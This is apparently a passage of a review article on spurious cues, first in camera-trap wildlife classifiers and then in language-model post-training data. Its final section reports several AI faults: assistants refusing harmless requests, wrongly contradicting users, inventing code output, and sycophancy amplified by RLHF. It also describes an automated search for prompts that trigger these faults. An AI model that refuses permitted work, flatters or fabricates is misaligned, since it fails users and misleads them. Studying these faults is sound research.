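### More sites instead of more frames

Covering more sites weakens the coincidences between scene detail and species, while more frames from the same sites leave them as they are. Gao and colleagues showed this mathematically for a linear model with unlimited data from each of $D$ sites. They compared the model's error at new sites with that of the best possible model. If sites can differ in $p$ ways, counting both habitat and scene detail, and $D$ is smaller than $p$, the average extra error is at least

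$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right)$$

where $C$ is the extra error of a model that ignores everything about the site. Their simulations used 505 ways in which sites could differ. With 50 sites, the model's extra error would be at least 90% of $C$, so it would gain almost nothing from knowing the habitat. With 250 sites, the minimum falls to about half of $C$. More pictures per site can't lower it, because the formula already assumes an unlimited number. Real networks aren't linear and nobody can count $p$ for a forest, so the formula can't tell a survey team how many cameras to buy.

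In *Improving AI performance in wildlife monitoring through species and environment-specific training*, Okuley, Aiello and colleagues (2025) chose training images for variety instead of volume. Their model detected only desert bighorn sheep. They tested it on 95,547 images from 36 water sources in the Mojave and Sonoran deserts, including five that were new to the model. They then retrained it on images that better represented the sites, and retrained it again after adding images taken in extreme conditions.

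| Version | Sheep missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.94% | 2.87% |
| Retrained on site-representative pictures | 6.23% | 15.22% |
| Retrained with extreme conditions added | 4.67% | 23.97% |

The first retrained version was the most accurate overall. Accuracy at the new water sources was only slightly lower than on the full test set. Lundeberg (2025), in *Wildlife researchers train AI to better identify animal species*, reports that about 10,000 training images were enough if the backgrounds varied. However, these results come from successive versions of one model, not from a controlled comparison of many backgrounds with few. All 36 sites were also desert water sources, so the new sites may have looked similar to those in the training data.

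Retraining also raised the false positive rate. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 pictures show sheep, and that the false positive rate is the share of the other 9,500 that the model labels as sheep. The original model would find 315 of the sheep pictures and raise 273 false alarms. The first retrained version would find 469 and raise about 1,450 false alarms. The second would find only eight more sheep pictures than the first and raise about 830 more false alarms. The extra false alarms may be acceptable to a team that checks every detection by eye, but they could badly distort an occupancy estimate.

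### Placement and the missing combinations

A team with a fixed number of cameras can record more backgrounds by moving them. Ten cameras left in place for six months record ten scenes, but if they are moved every month they record 60. If the team puts several cameras in each habitat and uses the same camera model and height throughout, no single boulder or type of flash will appear with only one species, though habitat will still predict the species. Sixty positions around the same ten places also provide less variety than 60 independent sites, and moving the cameras makes it harder to follow one place over the years.

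The most direct way to break a link between a cue and the target is to collect the missing combinations, such as bobcats at the coyote site. Even a few such pictures can make a large difference on Waterbirds, the benchmark of land and water birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that a standard network trained on all 4,795 pictures was 74.9% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. Removing the 240 pictures with mismatched backgrounds, 5% of the total, lowered that figure to 33.4%.

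Roder and Schweighofer note, however, that collecting rare combinations can be too expensive or impossible. In the two-site example, the camera at A recorded 90 coyotes and ten bobcats. If that took one season, recording as many bobcats as coyotes would take eight more at the same rate, even if no more coyotes came. The team could instead discard pictures until every combination had ten, but that would leave only 40 of the original 200. Collecting more pictures can also introduce a new cue. If the extra bobcats at A all came at night, darkness would help to predict "bobcat".

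### Cropping and masking

Developers can also change the pictures they already have, usually by using a detector to crop each one to the animal. Ahumada, Beery and colleagues (2024), in *To crop or not to crop*, found that cropping improved macro F1, which weights every species equally, by around 25% on a very large dataset.

Vyskočil and Picek (2024), in *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, tested whether removing the scenery left inside the crop would also help. They cropped the pictures from the 2018 study of the American Southwest with MegaDetector, a widely used animal detector. For a third version, they used a segmentation model to outline the animal and blanked out everything else. They trained three recent networks on each version. The table averages the networks' accuracy on pictures that contain animals.

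| Input | Training sites | New sites | Loss at new sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 84.6% | 55.9% | 28.7 points |
| Cropped to the animal | 89.0% | 75.7% | 13.3 points |
| Cropped and masked | 87.3% | 73.5% | 13.8 points |

Vyskočil and Picek round the losses to about 30 points for full images and 15 for crops. In the 2018 study, cropping reduced the gap in points but not the ratio between the two error rates. In Vyskočil and Picek's results the ratio also fell, from 2.9 to 2.2, which is better evidence that cropping reduces reliance on the site as well as enlarging the animal.

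Masking removes scenery without enlarging the animal, so it helps isolate the effect of the scenery. On average, masking didn't reduce the remaining loss, which suggests that the strip of ground around the animal didn't cause most of it. The remaining loss probably comes mainly from differences in angle, flash and pose, which masking doesn't remove. The segmentation model made mistakes on infrared pictures and small animals, so a perfect mask might have done somewhat better.

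### The detector's own biases

A detector also has gaps in its own training data. Cropping raised accuracy by about ten points on the American pictures and on a set from New Zealand, but by only 5.2 points on a set from Central Europe. Vyskočil and Picek suggest that MegaDetector had most likely not been trained on the European animals. The full-image networks were also already more accurate on the European set than on the American one, so there was less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

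Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, ran an early version of the detector on 4.8 million pictures from Idaho. Its average precision ranged from 0.885 to 0.988 across regions. It did very well on pictures with snow, although its camera-trap training pictures had included none, but it mistook branches and rocks for animals. The team removed detections that stayed in the same position for many frames, which could also remove an animal sleeping in front of the camera.

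Missed animals are harder to notice than false detections. Many teams use a detector to discard empty frames, which in Idaho spared people from reviewing about 80% of the pictures. When Vyskočil and Picek treated every picture without a detection as empty, accuracy was up to 18.5 points lower than when they ran a second classifier on the whole frame of those pictures. If the detector tends to miss one small species, that species disappears from the data before classification. The second classifier can recover it, but its input again includes all the scenery.

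The problem extends to newer tools built on the same detector. Google Research's *Where wild things roam* explains that SpeciesNet relies on MegaDetector to find which pixels contain animals. Teams can measure the bias by having people label a random sample of the frames the detector marks as empty, then comparing the share of missed animals by species and site.

### Replacing the background

Pasting animals onto other backgrounds artificially creates the missing combinations. Gao's team compared two versions on a collection with 243 training cameras. One pasted each animal onto a background from any camera. The other used only cameras that had recorded the same species, which roughly preserves the habitat. They made the same comparison with birdsong from nine training microphones, matching recordings by region and also varying the recording level. The scores are macro F1, in percent.

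| Training data | Familiar cameras | New cameras | Familiar microphones | New microphones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 46.5 | 30.2 | 70.0 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 47.1 | 34.7 | 76.0 | 33.7 |
| Matched background | 50.2 | 36.5 | 75.6 | 37.8 |

These backgrounds came only from training sites, so the gains at new cameras are cleaner evidence than those reported by Mesnage's team, which had pasted animals onto scenes from the test sites. Most of the gain for pictures came from simply varying the scene, and preserving the habitat added another 1.8 points, or 4.1 for birds. The best score at new cameras was still well below the unaltered network's score at familiar ones.

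Matching works less well when sites and species overlap very little. If a camera has recorded only coyotes, its background will still appear only with coyotes. Using any background breaks that link but also discards the habitat. In the team's simulations with few examples, removing all site information helped when there were few training sites and hurt when there were many. A project with only a handful of cameras may do better without habitat as a cue, since it can't yet distinguish habitat from scene detail.

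Roder and Schweighofer automated the pasting. People marked the patches containing the foreground in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds). A small network trained on these then separated animal from background in the rest. A generator filled the hole left by each animal, and the program pasted resized and rotated animals onto the filled backgrounds. With no mismatched pictures in the training data, accuracy on the worst combination of animal and background rose from 33.4% to 92.2%. The next-best method reached 79.1% and needed an exact outline of every bird.

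The quality of the filling hardly mattered, since the picture's average colour worked nearly as well as the generator. Marking too small an area as bird was far more harmful than marking too large a one, probably because pieces of the original bird stayed in the background and still indicated its label.

Waterbirds favours this method because its test pictures are birds pasted onto backgrounds, much like the training pictures the method produces. The other two benchmarks use synthetic images, one of dogs and one of vehicles. On the vehicles, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 9.5% to 87.2%, but the method brought no improvement on the easiest of the six dog tests. Unlike in the camera-trap data, using habitat does not help a model on any of the three benchmarks.

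Background replacement also leaves the camera's effects on the animal's appearance. A bobcat cut from an infrared picture is still grey when pasted onto a sunlit meadow. If most of the bobcats in the collection came from infrared cameras and most of the coyotes from daylight pictures, greyness will predict "bobcat" on every background.

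## Training and updating models when the cues remain

Cropping pictures, swapping backgrounds and adding sites can weaken a cue without removing it. Developers can also change how the model learns from the data they have. The best-known methods all require someone to divide the pictures into groups, and each can fail if the groups are wrong.

### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss in the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group $g$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

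$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Training only on the worst group at each step is unstable, so the usual algorithm trains on every group and gives each one a weight. After each step, it multiplies each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's loss and $\eta$ is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This gives groups with higher losses more influence on later steps.

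In the earlier example with coyotes and bobcats, the useful groups are the four combinations of species and site. The predictor with the lowest average loss has a loss of 0.10 on the typical combinations but 1.67 on the exceptions (bobcats at A and coyotes at B). A predictor that ignores the site has a loss of 0.50 in all four groups, so it does better under the group DRO objective.

If the developers group the pictures by site alone, group DRO changes nothing, because the original predictor has an average loss of 0.25 at each site and no other predictor does better at either. Grouping by an irrelevant variable, such as the month, would be just as useless if the species and sites had the same mix every month. Group DRO therefore needs labels for both the cue and the species, and Delzer and Bender note that every training and validation picture must have both. They also explain that a large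 network can memorise the few pictures in a small group, which lowers the loss without improving the network's predictions on new pictures. Developers counter this by penalising large parameters and stopping training early.

### Penalising unstable links

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose link to the label is the same at every site. A common version minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \left.\frac{\partial L_e(w f)}{\partial w}\right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

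where $L_e$ is the loss at site $e$, $f$ is the model's output in log-odds, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether making all the model's answers at a site slightly more or less confident would lower the loss there. A model that relies on an unstable cue can't have the right confidence everywhere. In the earlier digit experiment, for example, colour was a more reliable cue in one half of the training data than in the other. A network that used only colour would have to be too cautious in one half, too confident in the other, or both.

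IRM requires a site label for each picture but no label for the cue. It can still leave a model relying on a cue that occurs at only one site. In the coyote and bobcat example, the predictor that uses both the animal and the background has the right confidence at A and at B, so its penalty is zero. The predictor that uses only the animal also has zero penalty. IRM then selects the predictor with the lower average loss, which is the one that uses both.

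IRM also fails to remove a cue that has the same relationship to the species at every site. If one species is nocturnal at all the training sites, darkness predicts it equally well at each of them, so IRM does not discourage the model from using darkness. The same problem arises when developers don't know which site each picture came from and divide the pictures at random, because every cue then predicts the species about equally well in each group.

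### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary training. Developers freeze everything except the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer, and retrain that layer on equal numbers of pictures from each group:

$$\min_v \frac{1}{Gm} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(v \cdot \phi(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

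Here $\phi(x_i)$ denotes the frozen features of picture $i$, $v$ is the last layer's weights, $\ell$ is the loss, and there are $G$ groups of $m$ pictures each.

The method trains a new last layer on the assumption that the network has learned to detect the animal but gives that information too little weight. Some experiments on simplicity bias support this assumption. If the dominant cue has prevented the network from learning the animal's features at all, a new last layer will not help.

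DFR needs cue labels for only a small set of pictures, ideally ones that the network hasn't trained on. But the smallest group limits the size of that set. If the smallest groups are ten bobcats at site A and ten coyotes at site B, the balanced set has 40 pictures, ten from each of the four groups. Balancing species across sites also doesn't correct for another cue, such as darkness, if that cue still predicts the species in the balanced set.

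### Results on iWildCam

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift. One of them, iWildCam, has become a standard test for methods that address such shift. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), its training set has 129,809 images from 243 cameras. One test set has 8,154 images from the same cameras, and the other has 42,791 images from 48 new cameras. Models are scored by macro F1.

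Ordinary training scored 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. Group DRO scored 37.5 and 23.9, and IRM scored 22.4 and 15.1. Both methods did worse than ordinary training even at new cameras, where they were supposed to help.

One possible reason is that the benchmark treats each camera as a group, and the two-site example shows that neither method then necessarily discards a background that identifies its camera. The real cameras also differ in how hard their pictures are to classify, so group DRO may have given much of its weight to blurred pictures. By comparison, pasting animals onto matched backgrounds raised the score at new cameras by about six points in the experiment by Gao's team.

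Fish, another method from this period, favours parameter changes that help at several sites at once. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) reports that on an earlier version of iWildCam, Fish raised accuracy by about one point but lowered macro F1 by about one, so it seems to have improved results for common species and worsened them for rare ones.

Larger pretrained networks brought more progress. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022) introduced FLYP, which adapts CLIP to a new task by continuing its original training, using captions that contain the species name. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) proposed SAE-FT, which penalises the network for activating features that the same picture did not activate before adaptation.

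| Training method | Network | Familiar cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | ResNet-50 | 37.5 | 23.9 |
| IRM | ResNet-50 | 22.4 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary | PNASNet | 52.8 | 38.5 |
| Ordinary | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| SAE-FT | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary | CLIP ViT-L | 55.8 | 41.4 |
| FLYP | CLIP ViT-L, larger images | 59.9 | 46.0 |

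SAE-FT's score at new cameras varied by about 1.6 points between runs, so its one-point lead over the next-best method in the comparison could be due to chance.

*AutoFT* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest score among these studies. It searches for the best mixture of nine losses and penalties, judging each mixture on a small set of labelled pictures from outside the training distribution. On iWildCam, it reports beating the previous best by 6.0%. If that means points above FLYP's 46.0, the score at new cameras is about 52. The result suggests that a few pictures from other cameras can help in choosing a training method, even if the model never trains on them.

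Models have improved at new cameras mostly as they have improved at familiar ones. The gap between the two scores barely changed, from 14.3 points for PNASNet to 13.9 for FLYP, though it fell from 27% to 23% of the familiar-camera score. The two test sets contain different pictures and species, so the gap doesn't only reflect how much the models rely on the site.

### A comparison under the same conditions

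Delzer and Bender compared five remedies on nine image datasets showing coloured squares, celebrities' faces, tissue samples or ovarian follicles, starting each time from the same trained network. Eight of the datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, with a strong link between the cue and the label. The smallest groups had eight training and two validation images.

Besides group DRO and DFR, they tested three methods that use explanations of the network's answers:

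- **P-ClArC** estimates which direction in the network's features represents the cue, then removes it.
- **RR-ClArC** estimates the same direction and penalises the network for responding to it.
- **CFKD** edits each picture until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the label really should have changed. If not, the edited picture joins the training data with its old label.

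The table shows averages over the nine datasets, calculated from the published results with correct group labels. "Group average" gives every combination of label and cue equal weight.

| Method | Needs labels for the cue | Group average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
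| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had an advantage, however, because its teacher was another network, trained on a version of the data in which the cue didn't predict the label. A human expert could be the teacher instead, but would have to judge thousands of edited pictures. Bender also helped develop CFKD. CFKD didn't improve results on one of the two tissue datasets, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

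The conditions put DFR at a disadvantage because it had to reuse pictures from the original training set. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct. On the follicle dataset, which had 93 pictures per group, DFR raised the group average from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it usually trains a network from the start and here it had to repair one that was already trained.

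When the researchers had no cue labels, they tried to recover them by clustering maps of what the network used. This gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. On those five, DFR's average improvement fell from 5.9 points to 2.0, while group DRO's fell only from 7.3 to 6.5. On some tissue images, the clustering picked out a black bar that happened to appear in one class instead of the intended colour difference.

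Choosing between versions of a model was also unreliable. When a group has two validation pictures, measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This affected methods with many settings most, because a large search is likely to find a version that gets both pictures right by luck. Wildlife projects with few examples of a species at each site would have the same problem, but with hundreds of sites, whereas each of these datasets had one cue with two values.

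### Whether large pretrained models have removed the problem

A model trained on millions of pictures has seen so many backgrounds that no single site should matter much. Some regional classifiers now do well in new places. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* reports that DeepFaune-SSA was 90.1% accurate on datasets from outside its training data, with only 1.9 points between the best and worst of three habitats. The paper presents this as a sign that the model doesn't rely on any one habitat's background. This is reasonable evidence, but a model that relied on a different cue in each habitat could do equally well in all three.

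Adapting a large model to a smaller collection can bring back the problem of proxy features. *WildIng* (2026) tested CLIP on two sets of camera-trap pictures from outside the data used to adapt it. The original model was 39.14% accurate on one set and 34.67% on the other. With an added adapter, a small trained component, accuracy fell to 27.45% and 16.17%, respectively.

Jeon and colleagues give the most detailed evidence in StreamTrap, their benchmark of 546 camera traps. They tested whether labelled pictures from a camera would improve the accuracy there of BioCLIP 2, the broadly trained model whose accuracy varied so much between these cameras. They divided each camera's pictures into intervals of at least 30 days, updated the model on all pictures up to the end of one interval and tested it on the next. They averaged accuracy over species, so a rare species counted as much as a common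 one.

Ordinary updating, which adjusts the whole network to minimise cross-entropy, lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras selected from across the range of starting accuracies.

| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without updating | 75.8% |
| Ordinary updating on past data | 53.2% |
| Better recipe on past data | 82.2% |
| Better recipe on data from all intervals | 90.4% |

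The last row is an upper bound, since that model trained on pictures from the same intervals as the test pictures.

The better recipe still did worse than the original model, BioCLIP 2, at five of the 20 cameras. It raised average accuracy from 63.6% to 79.7% at the eight cameras where BioCLIP 2 had scored lowest, but average accuracy at the other 12 barely changed, from 84.0% to 83.9%.

### Class imbalance and changing scenes

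Much of the problem comes from the uneven mix of species. At a typical camera, the two most common species supplied about 71% of the pictures (roughly 4,500), while the two rarest supplied about 49 pictures combined. A network trained on such a collection can lower its loss by favouring the common species.

The better recipe changes the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{n_y e^{s_y}}{\sum_c n_c e^{s_c}}$$

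where $n_c$ is the number of training pictures of species $c$, $s_c$ is the model's score for that species, and $y$ is the correct species. The counts already favour the common species during training, so the scores don't have to. When the model is in use, it compares the scores without the counts. This counters the effect of label frequencies described under sampling effort.

The recipe also uses LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a small number of added ones. In a test on 20 cameras with data from all intervals, ordinary updating scored 85.9%, the new loss alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two together 90.3%.

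Imbalance between species matters even when change over time is not a factor. When Jeon's team trained on data from every interval at a site, ordinary updating did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras. With the better recipe, that number fell to 72. The test sets had equal numbers of each species, which made the imbalance especially harmful. Ordinary updating might do less harm than it did in these tests if a team only wants to sort next month's pictures and most of them show common species.

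Conditions at each camera also changed. To measure changes in the species mix, the researchers added up the absolute change in each species' share of the pictures from one interval to the next, then averaged the totals for each camera. The average was 0.12 at one camera and 0.77 at another. A value of 0.77 means that about 39% of the pictures in one interval would have had to switch species to match the mix in the next.

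The researchers gave examples of backgrounds changing with the seasons, the weather and plant growth, but they didn't measure these changes, so we can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from scenery. A boulder that stays in front of one camera can't help a model distinguish the species there because it appears with all of them, but snow can help it identify foxes if most of them came in winter. At the six cameras where the better recipe fell furthest below the original model, the training and test pictures differed sharply. For example, one set might be mostly daytime pictures and the other mostly night pictures.

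The researchers cropped each picture to the animal but enlarged the box by 50% to keep some background. If they made each side 50% longer, more than half of the crop lay outside the original box. They didn't repeat the test with tight crops, masks or the kind of background subtraction tried on the chimpanzee videos. Any of these would help separate the effect of the background from that of imbalance.

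The model also received a list of the species to expect at each camera. At ten cameras, replacing that list with all 1,096 species in the benchmark lowered BioCLIP 2's accuracy from 82.5% to 37.8%. The updated model's accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 76.7%. Local data therefore helps partly because it teaches the model which species live at a site. Like a geographic prior, that knowledge can make the model less likely to recognize a species that is new to the site.

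### What to monitor and when to retrain

Updating a model at the wrong time can do almost as much harm as failing to update it. Jeon and colleagues built a test from 80 cameras, with equal numbers of intervals where updating the model helped and where it hurt. Updating lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 65.3% in the intervals where it hurt, and raised it from 64.6% to 89.6% in those where it helped.

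Two automatic triggers for retraining need no new labels. One is based on low confidence, and the other on how far the new pictures' features lie from those of earlier ones. When tested, both gave the right decision only 47–48% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. On this evidence, a drop in confidence is a poor reason to retrain, though it may still be a good reason to look at some pictures.

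Stopping updates on a fixed schedule also has risks. At eight cameras that ran for more than a year, a model that stopped updating after the first quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1% on the rest, compared with 76.2% for one that never updated. Stopping halfway gave 77.8%, and stopping after three quarters gave 82.7%. These tests covered different periods, so easier pictures later may partly explain the rise, but a few months of data were clearly not always enough.

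The most reliable thing to monitor is accuracy on a fresh random sample that people label without seeing the model's answer. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, a team needs about 200 pictures from before the fall and 200 from after it, all from different bursts. Extra samples of rare species, and of frames that the detector marked as empty, would show errors that a random sample mostly misses.

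Teams should also record changes in how they collect the pictures. A moved camera, a new flash, fresh bait or cleared vegetation can each break a link that the model relies on, so teams should label a new sample straight after any such change. They should do the same if the predicted species mix changes suddenly, which could reflect either a real change in the animals or a new kind of mistake.

If accuracy has fallen, the team can train an updated model on the older labels and compare it with both the current model and the original pretrained one on the newest labelled pictures. It should deploy the update only if it does better on those pictures and still recognises the rare species. In the StreamTrap tests at ten cameras, when the test included rare species, the model trained on all intervals scored 66.8%, below the original model's 73.1%. A model meant for other cameras also needs to pass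 a test on held-out sites after each update, because training on more pictures from the same place can make it better there and worse elsewhere.

Old versions of a model are worth keeping. At 50 other cameras, Jeon's team found that choosing the best past or current model for each interval raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 86.1%. They chose each model using the test pictures' labels, so a real project would gain less. But if last winter's model does better than the current one on a small labelled sample from the first snow, the project can switch back to it without retraining.

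## Incidental cues in language-model training data

General-purpose assistants also learn from pooled collections. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which usually begins with examples of prompts and good answers. These examples come from many separate datasets, each written by particular people or other models to teach one behaviour, such as writing code, solving maths problems or refusing dangerous requests.

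*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi et al., 2026) shows that models also learn habits of wording and format that nobody meant to teach. The paper calls the separate post-training datasets "chunks". Most of its evidence comes from Tülu 3, an assistant that the research institute Ai2 built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Ai2 also released the training data, which includes about 940,000 example prompts and answers.

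The parallel with pooled camera sites is close:

| Camera traps | Post-training |
|---|---|
| Site | Source dataset |
| Scenery | Wording or format of the prompt |
| Species label | Behaviour, such as writing code or refusing |
| The animal's own features | What the user is asking for |
| A new site with a different mix of species | A user who writes in a dataset's style but wants something else |

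Formal wording predicts code if most formal prompts come from a coding dataset, just as the background at site A predicted "coyote" in the two-site example. This correlation can be stronger than at a camera site, because a dataset written to teach one behaviour may have hardly any examples of another.

### How SURF and TURF work

Murray's team built one tool to find misplaced behaviour and another to trace it to the training data. The first, SURF, starts from a written rubric that describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. It also uses a list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", which the researchers extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. Each round of the search has four steps:

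1. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
2. The model under test answers them.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it violates the rubric.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and makes their attributes more likely to appear in the next round.

The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel, because separate searches tend to find different faults. SURF needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose training data are private.

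TURF needs the training data. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer, and TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a faulty answer, one judge describes it without seeing the rubric, and a second judge picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers and counts how often their prompts fall into each cluster. The suspected trigger is the feature of the user's prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

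SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes produced unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF traced this to training prompts with "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of those uses come from one coding dataset.

TURF doesn't adjust for how common a feature is in the whole collection, so a feature found in most prompts would get a high count for almost any behaviour. Like the early steps of the wildlife audit, TURF therefore only identifies candidate cues.

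### Changing the format of a question

Murray and colleagues changed the format of maths questions without changing their content. One maths dataset supplies 6.8% of Tülu 3's training examples. LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, appears in 23% of that dataset's prompts but 0.07% of those in the other maths datasets. The dataset's answers use SymPy, a Python package for algebra, 65% of the time. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it may invent SymPy's output when it imitates these answers.

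Adding LaTeX to questions from another maths collection increased Tülu 3's use of SymPy by 50% and lowered its accuracy, because the SymPy results it invented were often wrong. The habit persisted through a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to maths problems.

In a second test, the researchers restyled 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, with phrases such as "You will be shown" and "Context:". Unlike those exercises, the restyled questions did not require answers such as "YES" or "No". Tülu 3's answers still became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, changed only slightly on the same questions, so the new style had not simply made them harder. This comparison makes the second test the better controlled of the two.

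Both results also affect how far to trust benchmark scores. A model may do badly on a reasoning test because the questions look like a different exercise, or do well because the questions look like its training data.

### Removing or balancing the examples

One of Tülu 3's datasets has about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. In about 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. A model can fit these examples equally well by rejecting only false claims or by rejecting any claim in this format. Tülu 3 partly learned to do the latter. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it wrongly replied that he hadn't.

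Murray's team trained models with different numbers of false claims to reject and true claims to accept. The models rejected fewer true claims when the team removed false-claim examples or added true-claim examples. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so reducing the error didn't require losing the intended behaviour. Adding true claims in the same format makes the format a weaker cue that a claim is false, just as collecting bobcats at the coyote site makes the site a weaker cue for coyotes. Removing the rest of the pushback dataset also reduced rejections of true claims, which suggests that several groups of examples contributed to the error.

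Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part maths problems with the harmless phrase "I hope it is correct". The pattern appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and 93% of the prompts in that two-part format have answers with the phrase. A model retrained on the same answers with the phrase deleted never used it. Changing the mix of training answers with and without the phrase also changed how often the model used it.

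These ablations covered only the first stage of post-training. Ai2 released versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage, and a comparison of three other habits showed that later stages strengthened some and weakened others but generally didn't remove them. Versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all learned the three habits tested, though the smallest showed them most consistently.

Tülu 3 rejected fewer true claims when other exchanges came before the question about an invention, even if those exchanges were examples of rejection. The model may have learned to use the format as a cue mainly when it appears in a short, isolated prompt, as it did in training.

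### What the percentages for commercial models mean

Murray and colleagues also ran SURF on several leading commercial models of the time. The table gives the percentage of 75 final search results that broke each rubric.

| Fault | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |
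| Analysis that ignores the user's needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Unneeded code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Unneeded maths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |

These are rates among prompts that a search selected for causing faults, not rates in ordinary use. The 100% for Sonnet 4.5 means it wrongly refused all 75 requests that the search ended with. Fifteen parallel searches of five rounds each would try 27,000 prompts, so a model that failed on only one prompt in 360 could still score 100%. A low rate is also hard to interpret because the search may have missed faults. Comparisons with Tülu 3 are particularly doubtful because the attributes came from its training prompts.

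The faults are repeatable. The researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. For most behaviours, the average failure rate was in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than for the original wording. Most of these tests gave the models no standing instructions. Failure rates fell sharply when the researchers added the long set of instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

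Some model errors depend on small changes in wording. Haiku 4.5 answered "No" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and in none of "Isn't 2+5=7?". It also said "No" every time to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Murray's team found no clear pattern in the wording, and they couldn't trace the cause without the training data.

### When the right behaviour is undefined

Murray and colleagues point out an important limit to the comparison with wildlife. Whether a picture shows a coyote does not depend on what the picture is for, so the correct label is defined even when the model gets it wrong. Post-training examples show that a behaviour should sometimes occur, but they rarely specify every situation in which it should.

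The percentages depend on the rubric and the judge as well as on the model, because some responses can't be marked right or wrong the way the sum 2+5=7 can. For example, GPT-5.1 turned a list of plans for different kinds of weather into Python code, and whether that was wrong depends on what the user wanted. The rubric for wrongful contradiction also counts it as a moderate fault to tell someone that the Earth is an oblate spheroid rather than round, though some users would welcome that correction.

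This also makes the data harder to repair. The researchers only had to know who invented what to balance the examples about inventions, but developers must decide which users want code before they can balance examples of when to write it. They also can't treat all wording as incidental, since "Write a Python function" should lead to code.

### Raters' habits in preference data

Later stages of post-training often use human judgements. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers. A common formula for the probability that raters prefer answer 1 is

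$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If raters tend to choose answers with a certain style, that style becomes a cue for the reward model.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured raters' preferences for features such as lists and jargon in 2,500 pairs of answers from a collection used to train many open reward models. Raters chose the answer formatted as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the answer with technical jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

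Even a weak habit can have a large effect. If two answers differ only in format, a preference of 65.5% corresponds to a score difference of 0.64. A reward model that learned this exactly would score the list higher in every such pair, just as the two-site predictor labelled every animal at A a coyote. According to Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, ideal training against a reward model $r$ changes the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ from $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to

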